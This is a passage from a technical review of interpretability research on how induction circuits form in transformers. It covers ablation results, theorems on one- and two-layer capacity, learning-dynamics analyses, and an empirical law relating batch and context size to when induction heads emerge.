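Removing whole groups of previous-token heads has given somewhat unclear results. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) switched off eight or nine of them in each of three models with about a billion active parameters, and accuracy on a synthetic induction test fell from only 1% to 5% to zero or nearly zero. In one model, removing randomly chosen heads caused most of the same drop. The results from the other two are consistent with the dependence that Singh and colleagues found, but they add little evidence for it because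 accuracy was so low to begin with.

### From images to text

The clamping task leaves out much of what makes text difficult. All its sequences have the same length, with images and labels in fixed positions, and only the last prediction counts. The first-layer heads therefore need to look back only from a label to its image. Singh and colleagues note that copying in the other direction, from a label to the next image, did not develop reliably. With one image per class, the query is an exact duplicate of an image in the context. A separate, pretrained network processes the images before they reach the transformer, so the model doesn't have to learn to represent them from scratch. The task also has no useful bigrams, so the experiments can't show how easier ways of predicting text affect the three subcircuits.

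Later interventions on text are less precise, but several provide evidence about parts of the account. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) changes how heads compute keys and values so that one layer can learn induction. On an induction task, a model with this change learned much faster than an ordinary two-layer transformer with twice as many parameters. Like the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues, the change removes the need for a separate previous-token head. The faster learning is consistent with the sharper drop that Singh and colleagues saw when they supplied a previous-token head.

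Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze the query and key weights of every head at their random starting values and trained everything else. Induction heads still formed. On a retrieval task with up to 30 pairs, the frozen model reached 97% accuracy, compared with 100% for an ordinary transformer. On educational web text, its loss was 3.16, compared with 3.05 for the ordinary transformer.

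Attention depends on the residual stream as well as on the query and key weights, so training can change the embeddings and the outputs of earlier layers until the fixed random weights produce useful matches. When Dong and colleagues replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions that ignored the input, accuracy on the retrieval task fell to 11%. Matching therefore has to depend on the tokens, but the model doesn't have to learn it in the query and key weights. Freezing a head's weights doesn't stop its behaviour from changing, which is another reason to clamp activations.

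Researchers can also discourage a circuit instead of supplying it. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) adds a penalty to the training loss of two-layer GPT-2 models whenever a head's attention resembles that of an induction head. The models train on 10 billion tokens of text, which is much closer to ordinary language modelling than training on two images and a query. But a penalty only discourages one attention pattern and can't isolate how quickly the other parts of the circuit would learn.

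The clearest test on text involves changing how much each token counts during training. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained two-layer, attention-only models with 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. They first analysed a finished model. For each head, they estimated how giving a token more weight in the loss would change how far the head's parameters could vary without making predictions much worse. One of the main patterns in these estimates separated repeated sequences from word endings. In a passage about an enzyme, for example, it picked out rare biological terms only from their second appearance.

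Wang and Murfet then trained new models in which the tokens most strongly associated with repetition counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four runs for each setting. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at a weight of zero. At weights of two and four, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of four often had three. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* also found fewer and weaker induction heads in a billion-parameter model trained with predictable repetitions left out of the loss.

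This intervention can't separate matching from copying to the output, because the same tokens train both. But Wang and Murfet also measured the previous-token heads, whose scores followed a similar pattern. Other uses for knowing the previous token, such as recognising common phrases, were apparently not enough to produce equally strong heads in these models. That fits the product model, in which a part gets little gradient while the others are missing.

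## Mathematical accounts of when the circuit forms

The product model of Singh and colleagues explains why a circuit with several unfinished parts learns slowly at first. But it contains no attention, so it can't predict how the delay depends on the length of the text or the size of the vocabulary. Predicting this requires calculations with a transformer or a recognisable simplification of one. Some of the resulting theorems concern what a transformer of a given size can compute, and others concern how long gradient descent takes to find the circuit. All of them simplify the model, the data or the training procedure, and most simplify all three.

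### What a single layer can't compute

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, give the earlier claim about one-layer models an exact form. The task is to perform induction at every position, using the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or to output a blank if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision does this correctly for all sequences of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols. Then

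$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c>0$. A two-layer transformer can do it with a fixed number of heads, vectors of a fixed length and a precision that grows only like $\log n$. Since $n$ is exponentially larger than $\log n$, so is the size that one layer needs.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Only Alice can send messages, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. Alice's bits are put into a sequence, with a marker from Bob in front of each, "?" for the bit he wants and 0 for the others. The sequence ends with another "?". If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?, and a model that performs induction outputs the 0 that followed the earlier "?".

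In a single layer, the key and value at each position depend only on that position and its token. Each head's output at the final "?" is a weighted average to which Alice's bits and Bob's markers contribute separately, so Alice can calculate her contribution without knowing the markers. She sends Bob one average vector and one total weight per head, which takes about $hmp$ bits, and Bob combines these with his own contribution to compute the answer. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $n$, Alice would have conveyed $k$ bits in far fewer than $k$ bits, which is impossible.

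The theorem holds for any embedding of tokens and positions and any calculation after the heads, so a bigger MLP doesn't help. It stops applying if the key at a position also depends on the token before it, as with the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues, because Alice then needs Bob's markers to calculate her share. It also assumes that the heads in the layer work in parallel. In an informal experiment, a single layer in which one head could read the other's output formed an induction head slightly earlier than an ordinary two-layer model.

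The theorem shows that any one-layer solution has to grow with the length of the text, but the bound is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, $hmp$ is about 147,000, while the model's context is only 1,024 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that one such layer could perform induction over that length, so it can't by itself explain why ordinary one-layer models fail to learn induction.

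### What two layers can compute

Two layers with one head each are enough for exact copying, even without MLPs. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves this with a construction in which the first layer uses only relative positions and the second uses only the similarity between tokens. The two layers act as the usual previous-token head and induction head, respectively.

Matching several symbols is harder than matching one. In a Markov chain of order $k$, the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols. The natural way to estimate it is to find every earlier place where those $k$ symbols occurred in that order and count what followed. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can represent this rule for every $k$. For $S$ symbols, the construction uses vectors of $6S+3$ numbers, relative position encodings, layer normalisation and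 an MLP between the two attention layers. A precision of order $\log T + k$ bits is enough to keep the error to order $1/T$, where $T$ is the sequence length. The best previous construction with one head per layer needed three layers.

In the proof, the first head combines several tokens into one vector. It attends to the previous $k$ positions with weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on, from the newest token to the oldest. For $k=2$, the position after A B stores 0.75 A + 0.25 B, while the position after B A stores 0.75 B + 0.25 A, so the vector records the order as well as the tokens.

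The second layer also needs a query that describes the last $k$ tokens, including the current one, encoded the same way as the stored mixtures. Earlier constructions used another head to build this query, but here the MLP builds it. The oldest token always makes up more than two thirds of the stored mixture, so the MLP can isolate it with a threshold, subtract it, rescale the remainder and add the current token. The second head then compares the query with the stored mixtures by cosine similarity, which is 1 only for an exact match. With sharp enough attention, the head therefore averages over only the tokens that followed exact matches.

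This qualifies Edelman and colleagues' finding that models with one head per layer did not learn patterns longer than pairs of tokens. Those models had no MLPs, and one head can record two earlier tokens if an MLP is available to separate them.

The attention has to be very sharp, though. If the last two tokens are A B, an earlier A C has a similarity of 0.9 and an earlier C B only 0.1. To give an exact match 100 times the weight of A C, the head has to multiply the similarities by about 46. The construction also favours partial matches on the older token, whereas D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained models gave more weight to the more recent one when that helped prediction. But on random third-order chains, where partial matches don't help prediction, a trained two-layer model did put the most weight on the oldest of the three tokens, as the construction does.

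The construction is also hard to apply to language because its vectors grow with the vocabulary. They have 21 numbers for three symbols, but would have more than 300,000 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. And proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. For chains of order one, *What One Cannot, Two Can* also proves that gradient descent comes close to the best possible loss on long sequences, but only with nearly all of the model fixed in advance. Training first adjusts one number per distance in the first layer, then freezes those and adjusts a single number that sets how sharply the second layer matches. The proof assumes that the MLP already works perfectly and leaves out layer normalisation during the first stage.

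### From 100,000 weights to three numbers

Muşat and colleagues fix less in advance. They use the usual labelled-example task, with $N$ item-label pairs before the query. The items and labels are random vectors, drawn anew for each sequence. The transformer has two attention-only layers with one head each. It concatenates each head's output with the existing vector instead of adding them, so the two cannot interfere. For vectors of $D$ numbers, it has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 if $D=64$.

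If all these weights start at zero, training only ever moves them in 19 directions, however large $D$ and $N$ are. The reason is a symmetry in the data. Rotate every item and label vector in the same way, and the new sequence is exactly as likely as the old one. The average gradient therefore can't prefer one set of axes to another. If $G$ is the part of the gradient that compares item vectors with item vectors, then

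$$G = E\,G\,E^\top$$

for every rotation or reflection $E$. Take an $E$ that flips the sign of one coordinate. All off-diagonal entries of $G$ in that row and column change sign, so they must be zero. Then take an $E$ that swaps two coordinates, and the corresponding diagonal entries must be equal. Only a multiple of the identity matrix satisfies both conditions, so a single number describes the whole block.

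The position vectors allow one more pattern, because a fixed transformation links the position vector of each item to that of its label. This gives 3 numbers for the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output, which Muşat and colleagues call pseudo-parameters. The rule also works for items the model has never seen, because a multiple of the identity treats every direction alike and so doesn't favour familiar items.

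During training, three of the 19 numbers grew much larger than the others, and together they form an induction circuit. They correspond to the three numbers in Reddy's formula for the loss, so this report uses the same letters: $p$ makes each label attend to the item before it, $m$ makes the query match the items that the labels have recorded, and $c$ outputs whatever the second layer retrieves. Reddy assumed these three numbers, whereas Muşat and colleagues derived them from the weights. When they allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed slightly sooner, so the other 16 don't help build it.

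They then calculated how long each number takes to exceed one half:

| Number | Time to emerge | Source of the early signal |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ (output) | Order $N$ | The correct label is a small part of an average over the whole context |
| $m$ (matching) | Order $N^2$ | The label's position holds a faint trace of its item, and gets little attention |
| $p$ (previous token) | Order $N^2$, always after $m$ | Matching and output already work, so better attention pays off at once |

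Before training, the second layer returns an average of about $2N$ items and labels. The correct label makes up roughly $1/(2N)$ of that average, and the gradient on $c$ is equally small. The gradient on $m$ is of order $1/N^2$ because matching is diluted in both layers. The untrained first layer also averages everything it sees, so an item makes up only a fraction of order $1/N$ of the output at its label's position, and the second layer gives that position only about $1/N$ of its attention. Once $m$ has grown, $p$ follows quickly. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the time for the output step and roughly quadruples the time for the whole circuit.

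Bietti and colleagues, and Reddy, saw the same order of learning in their own tasks, so the order seems fairly robust. The exact times depend on more assumptions:

- For the 19 directions, all weights start at exactly zero, each update uses the average gradient over all possible data, and the data are equally likely after rotation. The model merges each query matrix with its key matrix.
- For the times, training is continuous, only $p$, $m$ and $c$ can change, and all vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, which requires $D \ge 2N$.
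- The query always repeats the item in the last pair. The model can't exploit this, because the position vectors are random too.

The last assumption probably makes the task slower to learn. The final label averages over more tokens than any other label, so it carries the weakest trace of its item. If queries were spread evenly over the pairs, the early signal for matching would presumably be somewhat stronger.

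### The cost of finding one token among many

The dilution at the start of training doesn't require an induction circuit. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied it in about the simplest model that has it. Each sequence consists of $T$ random vectors of $d$ numbers, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last one. The model has to learn that function with a weight matrix and learn to ignore the other $T-1$ vectors. Its attention scores are $T$ trainable numbers that don't depend on the input.

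By symmetry, two quantities describe the whole training run. Let $w$ be how far the weight matrix has moved towards the right function, and $s$ how much higher the last vector's attention score is than the others'. Near the start,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{1+s}{\sqrt d\,T},\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}\approx\frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

Both begin at zero. As in the trigger task of Bietti and colleagues, attention can't improve until the model can use what it finds, so $s$ has to wait for $w$. Meanwhile $w$ grows slowly, because the right vector gets only $1/T$ of the attention. After that each speeds up the other, and the loss falls sharply. The time to leave the plateau, defined by a chosen drop $\varepsilon$ in the loss, is

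$$t_\varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right)$$

For $T=512$, $d=64$ and $\varepsilon=0.8$, this gives about 16,600 units of training time. Doubling the sequence length or quadrupling $d$ raises it to about 36,000. In simulations of the same model, the plateau's length followed the predicted scaling almost perfectly.

Repetition shortens the plateau, and Zucchet and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In one, a simple form of burstiness, the relevant vector occurs $B$ times in a sequence. It then gets $B/T$ of the initial attention instead of $1/T$, and the plateau becomes $B$ times shorter.

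The other kind is repetition across sequences. With probability $q$, the relevant vector is always the same special one. The model quickly learns the right output for that vector. This strengthens the training signal for attending to the right position, which in turn helps the model learn the rest of the function. The plateau shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{q^2d+(1-q)^2}$. For $d=64$, using the special vector half the time makes the plateau about four times shorter, but using it 10% of the time shortens the plateau by only 17%. The benefit is temporary, because the model gets fewer examples of the other vectors and takes longer to learn the function completely.

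The toy model's attention scores, unlike those in a transformer, can't depend on the content of the sequence. Zucchet and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two-layer transformers and the Adam optimiser, marking the relevant tokens and placing them at random. The plateau still grew with $T$ and $d$ and shrank with $B$, but the exponents were different: 0.80 rather than about 1 for $T$, and 1.29 rather than about 0.5 for $d$. The optimiser, the architecture and the details of the task all affected the exponents. The theory is therefore a good guide to which changes in the data will speed up learning, but not to the size of the speedup.

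They also trained transformers on a task that does require an induction head, in which a list of key-value pairs ends with one of the keys. The emergence time, defined as the number of updates needed to reach 5% accuracy, grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and with the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplied the emergence time by about 4.8, and doubling the vocabulary size multiplied it by about 1.7. The attention patterns in the two layers formed together in a single transition.

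Repetition within the context made the circuit emerge up to four times as fast, and repetition across sequences made it emerge up to twice as fast, even when the test data had no repetition. Too much repetition was harmful. If the query's key occurs at least twice in the context, the model can often succeed by choosing the most frequent value, and models trained on such contexts did badly on test sequences without repeats. With a lot of repetition, test accuracy sometimes recovered only very late in training.

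### Why simpler rules come first

These tasks leave the model little to learn except copying. *How Transformers Get Rich* adds a competitor. Its target has two parts, an induction head and a 4-gram rule, which predicts from the last three tokens alone. The proof finds four phases. The model learns the 4-gram part, stays on a plateau, acquires the induction part abruptly and then converges. The plateau lasts for a time of order

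$$\frac{(1+r)^2\,L\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w_*^2}$$

where $L$ is the length of the text, $\sigma$ the size of the starting weights, $r$ the weight of the 4-gram part relative to the induction part, and $w_*$ a measure of how sharply the target matches tokens.

Two things delay induction here. The first, as in the product model, is that matching depends on several weights that all start near zero, a problem that a rule using tokens at fixed distances doesn't have. The logarithm is typical of growth from a tiny start at a steady percentage rate, and reducing the starting weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the plateau. The second cause of delay is the share of the target that induction accounts for. Raising $r$ from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long. Bigram and trigram rules should form earlier still, since they only need to combine each token with its predecessor, which the first layer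 of an induction circuit already does.

The proof trains the layers one after the other, which is a substantial simplification, because it removes the delay that comes from two layers waiting for each other. This may explain why the plateau grows only in proportion to $L$. Other results fit the same pattern:

| Task | Attention patterns learned at once | How the delay grows with length |
|---|---|---|
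| Item and label in a single token (Nguyen and Reddy) | One | $N$ |
| Linear function of one vector among many | One | About $T$ |
| 4-gram and induction, layers trained in turn | One | $L$ |
| Labelled pairs with three adjustable numbers | Two | $N^2$ |
| Key-value pairs, measured in transformers | Two | $N^{2.25}$ |

Each pattern that has to form from uniform attention seems to add about one power of the length. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this also explains their high exponent, but nobody has proved it in general, and the models in the table differ in many other ways. All five tasks also score only one answer per sequence. In running text, a longer context brings more predictions and more repetition, so these bounds don't establish how context length affects emergence there.

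Muşat and Zucchet's later joint paper, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extends the symmetry argument to a broad class of tasks built from short blocks of tokens, and to models with more layers and heads. For a two-layer model that predicts the second token of a pair, the argument leaves 28 directions. Four of them matter in practice: $p$, $m$, $c$, and a direct link from each common token to its usual partner, stored in the weights. This memorized link can also compete with the circuit.

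The link forms first because it needs only one number to grow. As in Nguyen and Reddy's task, memorising then leaves fewer errors for the induction circuit to learn from. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries that are rare tokens, which have no usual partner, and $f_v$ the share of common queries whose partner in this context is not the usual one. The paper proves that the gradient on the induction circuit shrinks by a factor of

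$$f_r+(1-f_r)\,f_v$$

Suppose 20% of queries are rare, and common tokens have their usual partner 90% of the time. The factor is $0.2+0.8\times0.1=0.28$, so the circuit receives 28% of the gradient it would receive without the memory. A second theorem covers burstiness. If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times among many irrelevant ones, the gradient on the induction circuit is $b$ times as large as it would be with one occurrence.

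These formulas help explain three of the effects that Chan and colleagues observed: in-context learning improved with more classes, less predictable labels and burstiness. They also suggest that the memory delays induction but doesn't prevent it, unless almost no queries require the context. But the result about memory is exact only when the stored link is fully learned and the vocabulary is very large, and the result about burstiness is exact only when irrelevant pairs vastly outnumber relevant ones.

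The underlying theorem needs further simplifications. It fixes the matrices that determine what each head writes, so that different heads write into separate parts of the residual stream. It merges queries with keys, makes all embeddings orthogonal, gives the blocks random positions, and redraws the embeddings of rare tokens so that the model can't memorise them. The theorem proves only that a model whose weights already have the special structure will keep it. Experiments show that models with ordinary random weights move towards that structure.

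### When several circuits could do the job

A model with one head per layer has only one place for an induction circuit if it has two layers, but three places if it has three layers, because the previous-token head and the induction head can sit in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* varies the initial strength of matching in two of these three circuits and records which circuit the three-layer model ends up using as it learns to copy.

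Three circuits compete to form, and the one with the strongest start doesn't always win. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to win when its own matching starts out strong. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 is more likely to win when matching between layers 1 and 2 starts out strong, although it doesn't use that connection. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need strong initial matching both between its own layers and between layers 2 and 3.

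The likely explanation is that some circuits share parts. Both circuits that begin in layer 1 need a previous-token head there, so progress on one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 interferes with both because it needs layer 2 for its previous-token head and layer 3 for its induction head. If it starts strong, it can hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3 long enough for the one in layers 1 and 2 to form instead. The boundaries in the experiment fit this account. The switch from the circuit in layers 2 and 3 to either of the others is very sharp, while the two circuits that share layer 1 blend into each other.

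This is an experimental result interpreted using the theory, not a proof of the competition's outcome, and the model has only one head per layer. A model with several heads in each layer has many more possible pairs, some of which will share parts. Cooperation of this kind could explain the many-to-many wiring that Singh and colleagues found, but nobody has tested that.

### Matching content or counting positions

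All three of those circuits find the answer by comparing tokens. A model may instead find it by position, and *From Shortcut to Induction Head* proves when that happens in a version of the trigger task. Each training sequence has $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger, its output, another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens and the trigger again, so the output is always in the middle. For $\ell=3$, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model can match the trigger, or it can learn to look at position 5 from position 9, at position 6 from position 11, and so on. Both methods are perfectly accurate in training, but only matching still works when the two stretches of irrelevant tokens have different lengths.

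The distribution of lengths $\ell$ in the training data determines which method prevails. The deciding quantity is the "max-sum ratio", computed from the probability $q_\ell$ of each length.

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

With $K$ possible triggers, there are two thresholds, both of order $1/K$. Below the lower threshold, the trained model copies correctly for every combination of lengths, while above the higher one it fails on some combinations.

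The reason can be seen after one gradient step, when the attention matrix contains both methods. Each length strengthens its own positional link, such as the one from 9 to 5, roughly in proportion to $q_\ell/\ell$. But every length strengthens the same link between a trigger and the token after it, so those contributions add up. $R$ compares the strongest positional link with this sum. More triggers weaken matching because each trigger needs its own entry in the matrix, while all triggers share the positional links.

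If all sequences have the same length, $R=1$. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be any value from 3 to 8, $R$ is about 0.27. Shifting the range to 10 to 15 lowers $R$ to about 0.20, so longer sequences help even when the range is no wider. For $R to fall below the threshold, a range that starts at 1 must grow exponentially wider with the number of triggers, whereas a range that starts near $K$ only needs a width proportional to $K$. Longer sequences take more computation to process, and the paper derives the compromise that requires the least computation, in which the probability of each length is proportional to the length, up to $K$. For four triggers, lengths 1 to 4 would make up 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the data.

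In this setting, the shortcut always works on the training data, however diverse the lengths are. Diverse lengths lead the model to match content only because they make the shortcut slower to learn than matching. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show which method the model has learned.

The proof assumes a single-layer model whose input at each position already includes the previous token, so the model never has to learn a previous-token head. Tokens and positions have separate coordinates, and training starts from zero and takes one large gradient step for each of two matrices. Omitting the previous-token head is probably the most important of these drastic simplifications. Only the matching method needs that head, so a real model may learn the shortcut instead over a wider range of data. In experiments with a three-layer transformer trained in the ordinary way, more diverse lengths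 again improved accuracy on unequal stretches and reduced positional errors, but the transition was more gradual.

When the data repeat one block over and over, a model can use a related shortcut, counting back by the length of the block instead of matching tokens. In an informal experiment with random blocks of 16 to 48 tokens, a one-layer model spread its attention over the region about one block back. This reduced its loss on the repeated part from about 5.7 to 2.8, although its induction score never rose above about 0.06.

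Models with similar losses can also use different methods. In another small experiment, the training text consisted of a six-letter block written four times. A two-layer model reached a test loss of 1.40, and a one-layer model with smeared keys reached 1.24. The one-layer model seemed mostly to copy the letter five places back. The models' predictions differed on sequences with two different blocks, such as X Y Z R S T A B C D E F. The one-layer model had a slightly lower loss when the text continued with the second block (0.73) than when it returned to the first (0.99). The two-layer model had a much lower loss when the text returned to the first block (0.73) than when it continued with the second (6.42).

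The standard prefix-matching test can't always distinguish an induction head from a head that looks back a fixed distance. When $N$ random tokens are written out twice, every target is $N-1$ positions back, so a head that has learned to look back that distance would get a perfect score without comparing any tokens. Training on natural text is unlikely to teach a model one particular distance, but training on blocks of a fixed length can. In that case, the test is informative only if it uses blocks of a different length.

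## How repetition in text decides whether induction heads form

Most of the calculations so far describe tasks that score one answer per sequence, and copying always produces that answer. A language model has to predict every token of an ordinary text, and only some continue an earlier pattern. Aoyama and colleagues studied how much repetition a model needs to form induction heads, and what determines when they appear. They started with natural text, then used text sampled from natural bigram statistics, and finally text generated by invented Markov chains.

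### Batch size, context size and repeated bigrams

Aoyama and colleagues' main model was a GPT-2-style transformer with two layers, eight heads per layer and 50 million parameters. They trained it on a billion tokens of English web text from the CC100 collection and recorded the best prefix-matching score at 30 checkpoints. Each update used $B$ sequences (the batch size) of $C$ tokens (the context size). They varied $B$ from 4 to 512 with $C$ fixed at 1,024, then varied $C$ from 4 to 2,048 with $B$ fixed at 16.

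With larger batches, induction heads emerged after fewer updates, but the prefix-matching score then rose about as steeply as with smaller batches. Models trained with larger batches also ended up with weaker heads, probably because they had fewer updates. All models saw the same number of tokens, which allowed only about 1,900 updates at a batch size of 512, compared with 240,000 at a batch size of 4.

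Longer contexts made the heads emerge earlier and the score rise more steeply. No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Short context alone doesn't explain this, because Lieberum found that models easily learn induction from synthetic four-token sequences. But more than 95% of 16-token passages of web text contain no repeated bigram, so a model trained on them has almost nothing to copy.

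To test repetition separately, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and selected passages so that between 30% and 100% of them contained at least one repeated bigram. At 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, a larger share of passages with repetition made the score rise more steeply and end higher, but did not significantly change the emergence point. This is weak evidence that repetition has no effect on the emergence point, because there were only seven usable settings. The correlation of −0.64 (p = 0.12) suggests that more repetition may lead to earlier emergence, as it did in the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues. Selecting passages by repetition probably also changes their subject matter, since product listings contain more repetition than diaries.

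### A law for the emergence point

Aoyama and colleagues summarised the effects of batch and context size in one formula for the number of updates $U$ before induction heads emerge:

$$U=\frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},\qquad T=e^{13.26}\approx 574{,}000$$

They fitted it to 35 models: 15 two-layer models, 14 larger GPT-2-style models with 125 or 350 million parameters, and 6 models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

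For a small run with $B=16$ and $C=1{,}024$, the two powers are about 2.8 and 73.5. Dividing $T$ by their product gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so the heads should emerge after about 46 million tokens. For the Pythia models, with $B=1{,}024$ and $C=2{,}048$, the two powers are 13 and 113, and the predicted number of updates is about 390. At 2.1 million tokens per update, that is 0.8 billion tokens.

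The larger run therefore needs about a seventh as many updates but 18 times as many tokens. Earlier papers reported the phase change at anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion tokens, and differences in batch and context size may explain much of this spread.

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%. Additional tokens seem to help more when they lengthen sequences than when they add new ones, which would make sense if longer sequences contain more repetition. The difference may be smaller than in these percentages, however. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to six configurations with three random seeds each, the exponents averaged 0.47 for batch size and 0.59 for context size.

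These repeated runs also show where the formula is least accurate. The observed values below are geometric means over the three seeds, one of which was also used in the original fit.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
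| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens brought emergence forward by about 11%, instead of the predicted 35%. Quadrupling the batch size from 128 to 512 brought it forward by 16% instead of 40%. Both effects appear to level off, which a power law can't capture.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of .986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because both token counts are numbers of updates multiplied by $B \times C$, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million across the models. The two counts would therefore rise together even if the predictions of updates were quite poor. A better test is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. In five such tests, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still very good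 for a rule that uses only two settings chosen before training.

### Does model size matter?

Model size had no detectable effect on how many updates induction heads took to form, across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the formula, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.13. Given that interval, a model 100 times larger could need anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates.

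The available checkpoints also limit how precisely emergence can be timed in the largest models. All the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch and context sizes, and Pythia has no public checkpoints between updates 512 and 1,000. Howe (2026) examined five sets of Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Induction was absent in all of them at 1.07 billion tokens and strong at about 2.1 billion. Models of different sizes could develop induction at considerably different points in this interval, and the checkpoints would not show it. The predicted 0.8 billion tokens is also slightly early, though the measured emergence point marks the start of the rise, and its exact position depends on how one interpolates between the two checkpoints.

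Some evidence suggests that model size does affect the finished behaviour. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters could continue a repeated run of digits, using ten random seeds per size. Larger models learned this earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did. These results are compatible with the law, because a model can have an induction head well before the correct token becomes its top prediction. The test also used only one prompt. A reasonable reading is that model size has little effect on when the first induction heads start to form but may affect how soon the model can rely on them.

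The law also omits the learning rate, which was the same for all the GPT-2-style models. When Howe trained two-layer transformers on an invented language, halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between when the previous-token head formed and when induction began. Across 80 runs, this interval stayed fairly stable at roughly one sixth of the total time to emergence, so halving the learning rate must have delayed emergence considerably too. Chance matters less; with identical settings, 30 of Howe's runs acquired induction between updates 5,650 and 7,400.

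### Frequency and reliability

Counting passages with at least one repeated bigram is a crude way to measure repetition, because a passage with one repeated pair counts the same as a passage with 20. Aoyama and colleagues therefore defined two measures for individual tokens:

- **Frequency**, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context.
- **Reliability**, $P_B$, is the share of these repeated tokens whose next token also followed them earlier.

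In the sentence "Mrs Dursley met Mrs Potter and Mrs Dursley left", with each word as one token, three of the nine tokens are repeats: the second and third "Mrs" and the second "Dursley". The frequency is 3/9, or 0.33. Only the third "Mrs" has a successor that followed the same word earlier, so the reliability is 1/3. "Potter" would also have counted as a success after the third "Mrs", so a high reliability means that some earlier successor returns, but it may not be the latest one.

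For the second experiment, Aoyama and colleagues counted how often each token follows another in CC100, using a vocabulary of 10,000, and generated 64-token sequences from these bigram statistics. No token occurs twice in the first 32, so the second half has enough different tokens to repeat. In the second half, if the current token is a repeat, the next one is one of its earlier successors with a probability equal to the chosen reliability. In all other cases, the next token is a repeat with a probability equal to the chosen frequency. They then used the bigram statistics to choose among the permitted tokens.

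They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Induction heads formed in one region of this grid and not in the rest, with a fairly clear boundary between the two. At a reliability of 0.1, the heads never formed, even when the frequency was 0.9. At a frequency of 0.1, they formed whenever the reliability was 0.3 or higher.

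A logistic curve describes the best prefix-matching score at the end of training:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\bigl(4.299\,(0.472\ln P_A+1.251\ln P_B+2.322)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Setting the score to one half gives the boundary:

$$P_B=0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

On this curve, halving the frequency of repeats requires about 30% more reliability, and halving the reliability requires about six times the frequency. Even if every token were a repeat, the reliability would have to be about 0.16 for induction heads to form.

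At a frequency of 0.1, the fit puts the boundary at a reliability of 0.37, which is a little too high because the models switched somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3. The table compares the fitted and observed boundaries and adds a rough estimate of what a model can gain from copying.

| Reliability (frequency 0.1) | Fitted score | Did heads form? | Gain per repeated token, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | No | 0 |
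| 0.2 | 0.03 | No | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | Yes | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | Yes | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | Yes | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | Yes | 1.76 |

The fitted curve is typically off by about 0.14 across the whole grid, so it summarizes the region but doesn't give an exact threshold.

### Why reliability counts for more

The last column of the table suggests an explanation. It assumes that the bigram statistics stored in the weights already give the earlier successor a probability $b$ of 0.1. If that successor returns with probability $r$, a model that knows this can lower its average loss on repeated tokens by

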